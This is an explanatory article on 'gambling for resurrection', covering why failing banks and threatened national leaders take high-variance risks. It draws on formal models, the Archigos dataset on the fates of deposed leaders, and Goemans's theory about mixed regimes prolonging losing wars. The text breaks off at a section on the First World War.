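# Gambling for resurrection: how leaders' fear of punishment after losing office affects the risks they take

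## What is gambling for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection is a term from economics and political science for a bet that is bad for a country but gives a leader who is about to lose office a chance of keeping it. The usual setting is a war that is going badly. The leader can stop on poor terms and probably lose office, or fight on with some chance of victory and a larger chance of a defeat much worse than those terms. Fighting on may be plainly worse for the country, but a leader who expects to lose office anyway may still prefer it, since the extra losses fall on soldiers, taxpayers and whoever governs next.

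Gambling for resurrection requires a high-variance choice, meaning one whose possible outcomes lie far apart, whatever their average. An offensive that will either break the enemy's line or lose the army has much higher variance than a ceasefire on known terms. The gamble also depends on truncated punishment, which means that past some point a worse result for the country is no worse for the leader. For example, voters will dismiss a prime minister after a small defeat and can do no more than that after a catastrophe. A leader who would be punished much more harshly for a catastrophe than for a small defeat has a personal reason to stop before the catastrophe happens.

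### Insolvent banks

Economists applied the phrase to failing banks before political scientists took it up for wars. The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gave a stylised case of the underlying problem in 1990. A banker runs a bank with $1.1 million in assets, of which insured depositors supplied $1 million and the banker $100,000. The banker goes to a casino, bets everything the bank has on black, and bets another $100,000 of personal money on red. If black comes up, the bank's assets double to $2.2 million and the banker's net worth rises from $200,000 to $1.2 million, even after the loss on red. If red comes up, the bank has nothing left, but the winning personal bet leaves the banker with $200,000, exactly as before. The deposit insurer repays the depositors, and if it runs out of money the taxpayer does. (This ignores the green zero on the wheel.)

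Regulators do not let banks bet at casinos, but they permit many investments that are arguably just as risky. The owner of an insolvent bank can gamble on those instead, and has nothing left to protect because the owner's stake is already gone.

Many American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, were in that state in the 1980s. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast 1991) describes how a surge in interest rates between 1979 and 1981 wiped out the industry's net worth at market values. In 1981, about 85% of the roughly 3,750 insured thrifts lost money. Regulators merged or closed only some of the worst cases and let many insolvent thrifts stay open. A 1982 law then let thrifts hold a wider range of assets. If a risky investment failed, the owners of an insolvent thrift lost little or nothing, because the federal deposit insurer, backed by taxpayers, would eventually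 cover the additional loss. If the investment paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the profit.

The bill grew quickly. In late 1985 the industry's chief regulator told Congress that the insurer needed another $14–15 billion. Nearly two years later, when the problem was estimated at $50 billion, Congress passed a law that provided $10.8 billion. By 1989 the liabilities stood at $200 billion. (A history by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, cites a later official estimate of $160.1 billion for the total cost, including money from private sources.) Romer and Weingast thought that gambling for resurrection may well have caused most of this growth, though collapsing property markets and fraud also played a part. They mainly wanted to explain why anyone let the gambling continue, and they held Congress responsible for keeping the insurer short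 of money and holding regulators back from closing insolvent thrifts. Such a gamble can continue only while whoever bears the losses cannot stop it or does not try.

It is less clear how often troubled banks behave this way. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, found that many savings and loans took fewer risks after the US government stopped assisting failed ones in 1989, which fits the idea that the prospect of rescue had encouraged risk-taking. But Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, questioned the view, which they described as common in the banking literature, that distressed banks gamble in this way. A later version of their study, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), covers the years 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. In both periods, distressed banks on average cut their borrowing relative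 to their capital and became less risky on observable measures. Regulation, the value of a banking licence and managers' own interests all discourage gambling. The average can conceal a minority of reckless banks, which can do a great deal of damage. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about the political version of the argument, because the existence of an incentive to gamble does not show that most people who have it will act on it.

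### Downs and Rocke's argument

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) worked out the political version. They treated the leader as an agent who acts on behalf of a principal, the citizens. An agent often knows more than the principal about the matter at hand. Downs and Rocke thought this problem was particularly acute in foreign intervention, where a head of state can know much more than the citizens.

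A leader can fail the citizens by being too aggressive or by staying out of a conflict that the country ought to enter. Ideally, the citizens would dismiss a leader for a bad decision. But they do not know what the leader knew about the enemy's strength or the likely losses, so they cannot tell a reckless decision from a sound one that met with bad luck. Instead, they judge the leader by how the conflict turned out. This rule is crude. The citizens sometimes throw out a capable and blameless leader, and a well-meaning leader may lose office after making the best possible decision in a difficult case. But the rule also gives a leader who is tempted by a foreign adventure some reason to hold back.

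A leader whose war is going badly expects to lose office for stopping, because stopping will look like failure. Fighting on might still produce a result that the citizens would reward. If it makes matters worse, they will remove the leader, as they would have done anyway. The leader therefore continues a war that the citizens would end if they had the same information. Downs and Rocke called this effect paradoxical because the threat of removal that deters leaders from starting reckless wars also keeps unsuccessful wars going.

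It is hard to see how the citizens could fix the rule. If they promised to keep any leader who promptly abandoned a losing war, a reckless leader could start a war, see how it went, and withdraw without losing office, so the promise would remove much of the rule's deterrent effect. The citizens also might not keep the promise. Goemans and Fey (2008) model this second problem in *Risky but Rational*. Everyone in the model knows the relevant facts, but leaders still gamble because the people whose support they need cannot commit in advance to keeping a leader who has done poorly in a war. If the model is right, better-informed citizens would not be enough to end the problem.

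### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the conflict of interest. A leader is losing a war and can settle or fight on. If the leader settles, the country loses 20 and the leader has a 20% chance of keeping office. Fighting on has a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, the country gains 10 and the leader stays in office. If it fails, the country loses 60 and the leader loses office.

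| Choice | Country's expected result | Leader's chance of keeping office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settle | −20 | 20% |
| Fight on | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−60) = −39 | 30% |

On average the country does almost twice as badly if the war continues, and the leader's chance of survival rises by half.

The leader and citizens disagree about whether to continue the war across a wide range of odds. Citizens who knew the odds and cared only about the average result would prefer to fight on only if the chance of success were above 57%. A leader who cares only about office would fight on at any chance above 20%. Between those figures, the leader continues a war that informed citizens would stop, and for most of that range the leader expects to lose it.

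Now suppose that the country loses 600 instead of 60 if fighting on fails. The expected result of fighting on drops to −417, but the leader still has a 30% chance of staying in office, so the choice stays the same. Because of truncated punishment, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. The decision does depend on how a leader who stops is treated. If settling left the same selfish leader a 35% chance of staying in office, the leader would settle.

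Few leaders are quite that selfish. A leader who also cares about the country has to weigh a chance of personal survival ten percentage points higher against an expected loss of 19 to everyone else, and may well decide to settle. The example shows that fear of punishment pushes leaders toward gambling, but it doesn't show how many gamble as a result.

### Mistakes, taste for risk and diversionary war

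A leader who fights on believing the chance of success is 70%, when it is really 30%, has made a mistake. If the chance were 70%, the country's expected result would be −11, which is better than settling, so fighting on would be the right decision. A leader gambling for resurrection fights on despite believing the chance is only 30%. In both cases the war drags on and ends badly, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the leader believed at the time, such as minutes, diaries or private letters.

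The argument also doesn't require a leader who enjoys danger. In Downs and Rocke's model, some leaders are adventurous and others timid, but Goemans and Fey set out to show that leaders would gamble even without this difference. In their model, a group called the selectorate decides whether a leader stays in office, and the leader stays if more than half of its members support them. The better the war goes, the more likely each member is to support the leader.

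Suppose a leader needs the support of a majority of a selectorate of 201 people, who decide independently. If the present state of the war gives each of them a 45% chance of supporting the leader, the leader survives only about 8% of the time. A gamble that moves the 45% to either 40% or 50%, with equal odds, leaves average support unchanged but raises the leader's chance of survival to about 25%. This is because success gives the leader an even chance of staying in office, while failure only reduces a chance that was already small. For a leader who starts at 55%, a gamble with equal odds of 50% or 60% lowers the chance of survival from about 92% to about 75%. The majority rule alone therefore gives the same leader a reason to gamble when behind and play safe when ahead.

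Goemans and Fey also explained how a leader can create such a gamble. One way is to move troops from one part of the front and mass them elsewhere for a breakthrough, which raises both the chance of a great success and the chance that the enemy breaks through the thinned line. Another is to try a new weapon or strategy. In their model, these gambles leave the average outcome of the war unchanged, so the leader chooses only how much the outcome varies. The leader in the worked example also accepts a worse average.

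A diversionary war is a conflict started to improve a leader's position at home. It can be a gamble for resurrection if the leader is close to losing office and the war is a bad bet for the country. But a popular leader might also start one against a weak neighbour, expecting an easy win before an election, and that would not be a gamble for resurrection. Downs and Rocke described a gamble that leaders make during a war, which may have begun for quite different reasons.

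### What follows the loss of office

The comparison with banks is imperfect because the law limits what the owner of a failed bank can lose on the investment, while nothing similar protects a fallen ruler. Whether a leader retires safely or is executed depends largely on how they lose office. In a regular removal, the leader leaves under the accepted rules, such as through an election, term limit or retirement. In a forcible removal, the leader is driven out by force or the threat of it, such as in a coup, revolt or invasion. The leaders of a successful coup often exile, imprison or kill the old ruler to prevent them from rallying supporters and returning.

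Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, criticised earlier research for asking only how a policy affects a leader's chance of staying in office. In Goemans's data, roughly 8% of leaders were exiled, jailed or killed after a regular removal, compared with 80% after a forcible one. Goemans argued that leaders consider this risk when they choose a policy. Later accounts of the gamble include avoiding punishment in what leaders hope to gain. Prorok (2013), for example, argues that leaders prolong losing civil wars in the hope that victory will spare them.

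This change can strengthen or weaken the urge to gamble, as the worked example shows once the leader also cares about what happens after losing office. Keeping office is now scored at 100, a quiet retirement at 50, and prison or death at 0. The odds are the same as before.

| What a fallen leader faces | Leader's expected score from settling | Leader's expected score from fighting on |
| --- | --- | --- |
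| Retirement in either case | 60 | 65 |
| Prison or death in either case | 20 | 30 |
| Retirement after a settlement, prison or death after a failed gamble | 60 | 30 |

If every fallen leader can retire quietly, fighting on is only slightly better than settling, and a small inducement would be enough to make the leader settle. The advantage of fighting on doubles if every fallen leader faces prison or death, because the same ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival now spares the leader a much worse fate. Debs and Goemans reached a similar result in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, using a formal model of bargaining between states. In their model, leaders concede more for peace when losing office has milder consequences and when their tenure depends less on the outcome of the dispute.

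In the last row of the table, the punishment is as harsh as in the row above, but it falls only on a leader who gambles and fails, so settling is now a much better choice than gambling. Harsh punishment therefore encourages gambling when it follows a modest defeat as well as a ruinous one, and discourages gambling when the leader can survive a modest defeat. Goemans had built a theory on this difference in *War and Punishment* (2000), which singles out mixed regimes, moderately repressive ones between democracy and dictatorship, as those whose leaders see little added risk in continuing a losing war.

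## What happens to leaders after they lose office?

Whether a threatened leader has reason to gamble depends on what they can expect after losing office. Most of the evidence on this comes from a dataset called Archigos. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes the dataset, which covers 3,025 periods in office in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. For each period, it records how the leader gained and lost power and what happened to them in the year after they lost it.

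The leader is the person who actually holds power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. Rafael Trujillo counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president in those years.

### How Archigos records exits and fates

Archigos separates regular removals from forcible ones and classifies deaths from natural causes, illness and suicide separately. It divides forcible removals into those by domestic opponents, including assassinations, and those in which another state intervened directly. Coups that a foreign government arranged through local forces count as domestic, including the overthrows of Mossadeq in Iran and Allende in Chile. The country's own military carried out slightly more than half of the 501 forcible removals after 1918.

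Goemans and colleagues classify a leader's fate after losing office as no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death. They count house arrest as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy as exile because they treat an embassy as foreign territory. Many leaders went through more than one punishment, such as a short house arrest followed by exile, but they record only the harshest.

Archigos records what happened to leaders only up to one year after they lost power. Goemans and colleagues chose this limit so that they could attribute any punishment to what the leader had done in office. For example, Archigos lists Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's military ruler until he handed over to an elected government in 1979, as unpunished. A later military ruler, Sani Abacha, jailed him in 1995 over an alleged coup plot, but it would be a mistake to count that as punishment for having governed Nigeria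 in the 1970s.

The time limit also excludes later punishments. Augusto Pinochet of Chile is recorded as unpunished too, even though British police arrested him in London in 1998, eight years after he left the presidency, over crimes committed under his rule. The case notes behind Archigos mention some later punishments, but Goemans and colleagues don't claim to have collected them all.

### Fates by manner of removal

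The most widely used figures come from Chiozza and Goemans's *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) and cover 1919–2003. Of 1,485 leaders who left office through regular procedures, 93% stayed free. Of 489 who were removed by force, 20% stayed free, 40% went into exile, 23% went to jail and 17% were killed by their opponents.

The figures in *Introducing Archigos*, which start in 1875, are very similar. They also show removals by foreign states separately.

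| How the leader lost office | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Jail | Killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular removal | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Force by domestic opponents | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Foreign and domestic enemies punished about the same share of the leaders they removed, but domestic opponents had removed almost all of the leaders who were killed within a year of losing office (114 of 118). Some of this difference may come from the one-year limit, since foreign occupiers can take longer to put a captive on trial. American forces drove Saddam Hussein from power in April 2003 and captured him eight months later, and Iraq executed him three years after that. Because the execution fell outside the one-year limit, Archigos records his fate as jail.

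The averages hide large differences between countries. Wim Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's part in the failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, then took well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies. In Haiti, 64% of leaders suffered some punishment after leaving office. Between 1908 and 1915, a series of Haitian presidents suffered exile, a bombing, prison and execution, and a mob dragged the last of them out of the French legation and tore him to pieces.

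Debs and Goemans (2010) found that 7% of democratic leaders were punished after losing office, compared with 41% of nondemocratic leaders. Leaders who came to power irregularly also have much more reason than others to expect a forcible removal. In the Archigos data, they were over three times as likely to lose power irregularly.

### Why successors punish the fallen

A living former ruler can return to power. Obasanjo did so peacefully, winning Nigeria's presidential election in 1999, a year after he left prison. Others return with an army. As Goemans pointed out, the people who remove a leader by force usually want the office for themselves, so they have the most to lose if that leader returns.

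Debs (2010) modelled this formally, with one leader and several rival factions. The leader first decides whether to democratise. The players then decide whether to keep the leader in office and, if not, whether to eliminate them. Finally, the survivors divide a dollar, which represents the gains from politics.

An ousted leader who still has loyal soldiers can use them to demand a share of power. The leader would promise to stay out of politics in return for safety, but the other factions know that the leader could break this promise once the danger has passed. They may therefore kill a leader whom they would have spared if the promise had been binding. The greater the leader's capacity for violence, the more reason they have to do so, which means that the armed following that keeps a dictator in office also puts him in more danger after he loses it.

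A leader's fate also depends on who takes over. In a later article, *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?*, Debs argues that a deposed general is a serious threat to another military ruler, who holds power through the same skills. He is less of a threat to an elected president, because skill in violence matters less where elections decide who governs. Military dictators can therefore expect milder treatment from a democracy than from another dictator, which gives them a reason to move to democracy quickly. Debs supports this with evidence from after the Second World War.

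The Archigos data fit the argument reasonably well. Goemans and colleagues found that, in 56 transitions to democracy after 1974, 16 of the outgoing rulers (29%) went into exile or prison within a year. Democracy should not be credited with the whole gap between that figure and the 80% for forcible removals, since many of these rulers negotiated their departure and might have tried to stay if they had expected worse. New democracies that punished their former rulers were slightly more likely to collapse, which might be a reason for restraint or might only mean that unstable governments are more likely to punish.

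Fear of a comeback is surely not the only motive for punishing former leaders. Some successors want revenge or the old ruler's money, and some courts convict former leaders because they committed crimes. Debs's argument explains what follows a coup better than it explains a trial in a settled democracy, where a former president would have to win an election to return to power.

Another puzzle is why anyone would want to be president of a country like Haiti. Goemans and colleagues suggest that staying out of office may be no safer, because rulers also persecute rivals who have never held power, and that a president at least has a chance to get very rich.

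### Is exile a punishment or a refuge?

Exile is the most common punishment in Archigos, making up 376 of the 648 cases, though whether it should count as a punishment is debatable. An exile loses power, home and usually a good deal of money, and then depends on the goodwill of a host government. But a leader who flees by plane as rebels approach the capital has often chosen exile to escape prison or death.

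If exile were not counted as punishment, the share of leaders punished after removal by domestic force would drop from 81% to 38%. The relative gap between forcible and regular removal would widen, however, because only 2% of leaders who left office regularly were jailed or died. Leaders removed by domestic force were about 12 times as likely to be punished as those who left regularly if exile is counted, and about 19 times as likely if it is not.

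Exile also makes the figures for jail and death hard to interpret, because the leaders in most danger got away first. The figures therefore understate the risk to a ruler with no escape route. That risk matters to a leader deciding whether to fight on, but Archigos can't be used to estimate it, because the leaders who escaped may differ in many ways from those who didn't.

### How much the correlation shows

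The link between how leaders lose office and what happens to them afterwards remains strong when every leader who died, whether in a coup or afterwards, is left out. Including them could exaggerate the link, because an assassin removes a leader from office and kills them in the same act. Of the remaining 453 leaders whom domestic opponents removed by force, 76% went into exile or jail.

A more serious problem is that leaders can influence how they leave office. A ruler who has few enemies, or who has been promised safety, can retire safely. One who expects to be executed will try to hold on, and may leave only when soldiers force him out. In that case the expected punishment is as much a cause of the forcible removal as a result of it. Countries with violent politics will also tend to have both more coups and harsher treatment of former rulers, even if neither causes the other.

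So a dictator shouldn't take 93% as the odds of staying free after a voluntary resignation. The leaders behind that figure include a great many elected prime ministers who had nothing to answer for, and some caretakers who barely had time to do anything wrong. (One leader in twenty in Archigos lasted less than three weeks.)

### Recent cases and later prosecutions

Two recent cases follow the usual pattern for forcible removal. A popular uprising drove Sheikh Hasina from power in Bangladesh in August 2024, and she fled to India. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December, and he fled to Russia. Archigos would count both as forcible removals followed by exile. In November 2025, a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced Hasina to death in her absence over the killing of protesters, so in her case, at least, exile has clearly offered protection.

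Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea belongs to the small group of leaders who leave office through regular procedures and are in jail within a year. He declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. He has been in detention since July 2025. Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that a seven-year term became final in July 2026, for offenses that include failing to consult the cabinet properly and using presidential guards to resist arrest.

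Yoon has also appealed against a life sentence for rebellion. The special counsel asked for the death penalty again at the appeal trial in June, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon on insurrection charges* (2026). Yoon's lawyers have appealed against a further 30-year sentence for treason linked to drones that entered North Korea, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-president Yoon's legal team files appeal against general treason sentence* (2026).

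Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 and left office when his term ended. He was free a year later, so by the rules of Archigos he would be one of the 93%. In September 2025, however, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup to stay in power, and he began serving the sentence that November.

Prosecutions like this mean that the one-year figures understate the risk to leaders who leave office by regular means, especially in countries where courts are independent and slow. The size of the error is hard to judge from a handful of famous trials. A few late prosecutions would barely change a figure based on well over a thousand leaders, but they may strongly influence a leader who reads about them and has committed similar acts.

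Yoon and Bolsonaro went to prison largely for what they did to keep or extend their power. Punishing leaders for such acts, rather than for losing office, gives them a reason to leave peacefully instead of gambling to stay.

### After a lost war

Leaders who have just lost a war are the most relevant to the gamble, but there are few of them. The figures cover 49 and record each one's status through the first year after the defeat.

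| Fate in the first year after defeat | Leaders |
| --- | --- |
| Kept power | 25 |
| Went into exile | 12 |
| Went to jail | 7 |
| Lost power but stayed free | 3 |
| Died naturally | 2 |

About half of the 49 losers were still in power a year later. Excluding two natural deaths, 19 of the 22 leaders who lost power (86%) went into exile or jail, which is close to the rate for forcible removals in general. None of the 49 is recorded as killed, although the one-year limit would exclude an execution that followed a long imprisonment.

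Of all 49 leaders, 39% were exiled or jailed within the year. With so few cases, the usual confidence interval runs from about a quarter to a half. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if each defeat were a separate event, when a single large war can bring down several governments at once.

*Leaders and Conflict*, Goemans's summary of his research on leaders' fates, reports that leaders who lose a war are significantly more likely to suffer exile, jail or death than if they had not fought one, so the punishment for defeat is not limited to losing office. If that is right, a leader who is safe at home risks more than office by starting a war.

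The 49 cases don't establish what a leader should expect once a war is going badly. At that point the leader must choose between a moderate defeat now and the risk of a disastrous one later, and the cases include both kinds of defeat. Dividing them by size of defeat and by three types of regime would leave an average of only about eight leaders in each group.

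## Why might moderately repressive regimes be the slowest to give up a losing war?

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argued that leaders weigh what would happen to them personally after a moderate or a disastrous defeat, and that their fate depends on the type of regime they lead. A moderate defeat has limited terms, such as the loss of a province, while a disastrous one leaves the state or its regime at the victor's mercy.

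The theory classifies regimes by how much they repress the population and how much of it they exclude from power. Democracies do little of either, dictatorships do a great deal of both, and mixed regimes lie in between. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) described mixed regimes as containing several competing groups and keeping a substantial part of the people out of power. A monarchy with a weak parliament and a narrow franchise would fit this description.

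### What each defeat means for the leader

A dictator can survive a moderate defeat because the army and police can put down the unrest that follows. After an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991, Saddam Hussein accepted humiliating terms, crushed the uprisings that broke out across Iraq within weeks, and ruled for another twelve years. A disastrous defeat is much more dangerous because it can destroy the forces that keep the regime in power. Goemans also thought autocrats stop early because their enemies at home might otherwise overthrow them.

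Democratic leaders can't repress voters, so even a moderate defeat will probably end their time in office, but they can then retire safely. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister who sent troops to Suez in 1956 and had to withdraw them, resigned within weeks, citing ill health, and later entered the House of Lords as an earl. A disastrous defeat removes that safety. Paul Reynaud, prime minister of France until days before the armistice with Germany in June 1940, spent most of the next five years in captivity.

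Leaders of mixed regimes lack the force to hold down an angry population and their rivals within the regime, and they can't count on courts and elections to let them retire in peace. A moderate defeat is therefore likely to cost them their freedom or their life as well as their office. A disastrous defeat would bring no worse punishment, so these leaders reach the maximum punishment at a much smaller defeat than democrats or dictators do.

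Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to a leader, losing it safely is worth 0, and losing it with punishment is worth −3. Suppose also that the country still has a 10% chance of winning. If it fights on and loses, the defeat will be disastrous, and the leader will be punished under any of the three regimes. Fighting on is therefore worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6 to the leader of each.

| Regime | What a moderate defeat brings the leader | Value of settling | Value of fighting on |
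| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictatorship | Stays in power | 1 | −2.6 |
| Democracy | Loses office, stays free | 0 | −2.6 |
| Mixed regime | Loses office, suffers punishment | −3 | −2.6 |

Only the mixed-regime leader does better by fighting on. Fighting lowers the chance of punishment only from 100% to 90%, but the leader gives up nothing by trying, and so would fight on at any chance of victory above zero. The democrat would need a chance above 75%. The dictator would settle at any odds, because settling already guarantees staying in office.

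In this example, the democrat settles only because a disaster could lead to punishment. If a democrat would lose only office however badly the war ended, fighting on would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. That is more than the 0 from settling, so the democrat would gamble too, like the leader in Downs and Rocke's argument. But with these numbers, a 4% chance that a disaster would lead to exile, prison or death is enough to make the democrat settle.

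Leaders of democracies may therefore behave differently in different wars. A prime minister with a powerful enemy on the border has some reason to fear Reynaud's fate, but an American president losing a war on another continent does not. North Vietnam was never going to imprison Lyndon Johnson or Richard Nixon, so the fear of punishment gave them no reason to end the Vietnam War early.

The result for mixed regimes is also fragile because the table assumes that a moderate defeat makes punishment certain. If a leader who settles has some chance of a safe retirement, then at a 10% chance of victory the leader will fight on only if the risk of punishment after a moderate defeat is above about 87%. At a 30% chance of victory, a risk of 60% is enough. The theory therefore works only if moderate defeats are almost as dangerous to these leaders as disasters are, at least when the war is close to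 hopeless.

### Why bad news can raise war aims

Each side in a war has minimum terms for peace, and the war can end only when the two sides' terms are compatible. Goemans, in *War and Punishment*, criticised the older view that a war ends once the loser decides to give up. He argued that the winner can respond by asking for more, as Germany did when Russia tried to leave the First World War. A battle that reveals who is stronger brings peace closer only if the loser lowers its demands by more than the winner raises them.

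Suppose two states are fighting over 100 villages. One will accept no fewer than 60 to stop and the other no fewer than 50, so they are 10 villages short of a deal. The first state then wins a battle and raises its minimum to 70. Peace is possible if the loser lowers its minimum to 25, but if the loser keeps it at 50, the gap doubles to 20.

Goemans argued that mixed regimes refuse to lower their war aims, and sometimes even raise them after learning that they will probably lose. Their leaders would be punished at home for even a small loss, so they need a settlement good enough to satisfy supporters and buy off rivals. How good it must be depends on how long and deadly the war has been. Ten villages might justify a war that lasted three months and killed 5,000 soldiers, but they would be hard to justify after two years and 200,000 deaths. A war that goes badly therefore raises the leader's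 minimum terms while reducing the chance of getting even the old ones.

A leader in this position also has little reason to choose a cautious defence, which might save most of the country's territory but can't deliver the large gain the leader needs. A high-variance choice, such as a breakthrough offensive or an attack on a new front, is more attractive.

Rising aims after bad news are a useful test of the theory because the simplest account of bargaining in war predicts the opposite. In that account, states fight because they disagree about who is stronger, fighting corrects their estimates, and the loser asks for less. Slantchev, reviewing two books from 2009 on how wars end, noted that this account seems unable to explain very long wars or the many cases in which war aims moved in the wrong direction. (Most wars last less than six months, so it may still be adequate for the majority.)

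But fear of punishment is only one possible reason for refusing moderate terms. The losing side may also expect the winner to demand more later. Goemans gave the example of Czechoslovakia, which in 1938 surrendered the Sudetenland, including its main border defences, in return for Hitler's promise that this was his last demand. Germany invaded the rest of the country less than six months later. A government that remembers such a case might fight on against poor odds even if its leader could retire safely.

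### The statistical evidence

Goemans found that wars with a losing mixed regime lasted longer and caused more battle deaths on both sides than other wars. The theory predicts this, because an enemy that wants to stop can't do so while the losing side rejects every moderate settlement. The two results shouldn't count as separate confirmations, since longer wars usually kill more soldiers.

States have fought only about a hundred wars against each other since 1815, by the usual definition of at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a single enormous war can have a large effect on the averages. The First World War lasted more than four years and killed millions of soldiers, and its losers included Germany and Russia, both mixed regimes in Goemans's classification.

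Small numbers are an even greater problem for the claim about leaders' fates. Archigos has only about eight defeated leaders for each combination of regime and defeat. Even if all eight were punished, the usual confidence interval for the underlying risk would run from 63% to 100%. In the example above, a mixed-regime leader with a 10% chance of victory would prefer to fight on only if the risk of punishment after moderate defeat was at least about 87%. So few cases could show that moderate defeat is dangerous for such leaders, but probably not that it is nearly as dangerous as disaster.

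Long wars may also lead to harsher punishment, rather than the other way around. A leader who accepts a poor peace after four months has much less to answer for than one who accepts the same peace after four years. If mixed regimes fought longer wars for some other reason, such as the strength of their alliances, their leaders would face angrier populations and more punishment at the end. Long wars and harsh punishment would then go together even if no leader had prolonged a war out of fear. The theory depends on the punishment leaders expected when they could have stopped fighting, and what eventually happened to them is an imperfect guide to that.

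### Which regimes are mixed, and which defeats are moderate?

Classifying regimes takes a good deal of judgement. Argentina's military junta killed thousands of its opponents, so it looks like a repressive dictatorship that should have survived a limited defeat. But General Galtieri fell from power within days of losing the Falkland Islands in 1982, and a military court later sentenced him to prison for his handling of the war. A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps reasonably, that the junta was a mixed regime because the army, navy and air force competed for power within it. But if researchers classify regimes by what happened to their leaders, no case can count against the theory, so they have to use only information from before the defeat.

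The size of a defeat raises a similar problem. A war that ends with a lost province and a revolution might count as a moderate defeat if judged by the peace terms, or a disastrous one if judged by the fate of the regime. Judging by the regime's fate would make the leader's punishment part of the definition of disaster. Regimes also change during long wars. A government that begins with a functioning parliament may be censoring newspapers and jailing strikers three years later, and it is unclear which version of the regime the leader's expectations should depend on.

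### Dictators and their armies

Goemans's later paper *Which Way Out?* raises a doubt about the claim that dictators can stay in power after a moderate defeat, because it gives several reasons why defeat makes a coup more likely. Armies often reorganise after losing a war, so officers who performed badly fear for their careers and may seize power to prevent the reorganisation. They may also want to block a peace treaty that limits the size of the army. Defeat also makes the leader look incompetent, which helps plotters find support.

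A dictator needs the army to put down unrest after a defeat, but the army also has the most reason to be angry about the defeat. Saddam Hussein kept enough loyal troops to survive in 1991, while Galtieri's fellow officers removed him after the Falklands War. Whether a dictator can safely accept a moderate defeat may depend less on how repressive the regime is than on whether its soldiers have another leader to support. For example, a ruler with several rival security forces might be safer than one who depends on a single united officer corps.

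The same study fits the theory better for democracies. Goemans found that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly changes the risk of forcible removal. Democratic leaders mostly face regular removal, so they may have a fair chance of keeping office after a poor settlement. This would weaken their reason to gamble, even in a distant war. If the democrat in the example has a 20% chance of keeping office after a settlement, settling is worth 0.2, more than the 0.1 from fighting on when the worst possible outcome is dismissal.

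The gamble also depends on victory helping the leader, but Goemans cites earlier research with Chiozza which found that victory does not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office. Winston Churchill lost an election weeks after the defeat of Germany. Still, even if victory only allowed a mixed-regime leader to retire safely, fighting on in the example would be worth −2.7, slightly better than certain punishment.

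Much of the other evidence on leaders' fates doesn't separate mixed regimes from dictatorships. Debs and Goemans found a gap between democratic and nondemocratic leaders, which supports the view that democratic leaders have less to fear from losing office. But their finding can't show that leaders of mixed regimes have more to fear from a moderate defeat than dictators do, which is the distinctive part of the theory. If the two types of nondemocratic leader faced similar risks, the theory would reduce to a contrast between leaders who can retire safely and leaders who can't.

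### Other reasons for long wars

The theory also has to explain why the competing groups in a mixed regime let the leader keep fighting. Citizens may not know how badly the war is going, but ministers and generals usually do, and they could replace the leader with someone willing to settle. One possible answer is that a moderate defeat would set off a revolution by the excluded population, which would threaten the whole ruling group, so a new leader would face the same choice. But if only the leader would be punished, the others have good reason to remove the leader and make peace, and the war should end sooner than the theory predicts.

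Democracies may also be slow to accept bad terms. Nakao (2022) used formal models to examine two explanations for why democracies tend not to win long wars. One is that democratic leaders face high audience costs, meaning a loss of support at home, if they abandon a prewar commitment too quickly, so they are slow to end a war on unfavourable terms. The other is that democratic armies fight less effectively as a war goes on. Only the audience-cost explanation conflicts with Goemans's claim that democratic leaders settle early. It is hard to tell from the outcomes of wars which explanation is right, because both lead to similar predictions about the strategies states choose.

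The Korean War shows that a war can drag on without a mixed regime among the main powers involved. For the last fifteen months, the front hardly moved, and the main dispute blocking a ceasefire was whether prisoners would have to return home against their will. The two books Slantchev reviewed explain this delay differently. Dan Reiter argues that the United States feared a full exchange would strengthen the communist armies, which would get back many more soldiers. Elizabeth Stanley argues that Stalin benefited from the war and kept China in it until his death in March 1953.

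Slantchev found neither account fully convincing and sketched another, in which Mao had domestic reasons to keep fighting, including consolidating power and pushing through painful policies, until the threat of American escalation changed his calculation. In this version, a dictator in no immediate danger of losing office could still benefit personally from a longer war. Slantchev did not insist that this was what happened, but used it to show that theories this general leave historians enough freedom of interpretation to make the same events fit several of them.

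## Does the First World War bear the theory out?

Goemans developed the theory alongside studies of four countries in the First World War. He classified Germany and Russia as mixed regimes, and France and Britain as democracies. If he was right, German and Russian leaders should have kept or raised their terms for peace when they learned they were losing, while French and British leaders should have lowered theirs after bad news. There should also be signs that the Germans and Russians refused moderate terms because they feared what would follow at home.

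### What Germany's rulers feared

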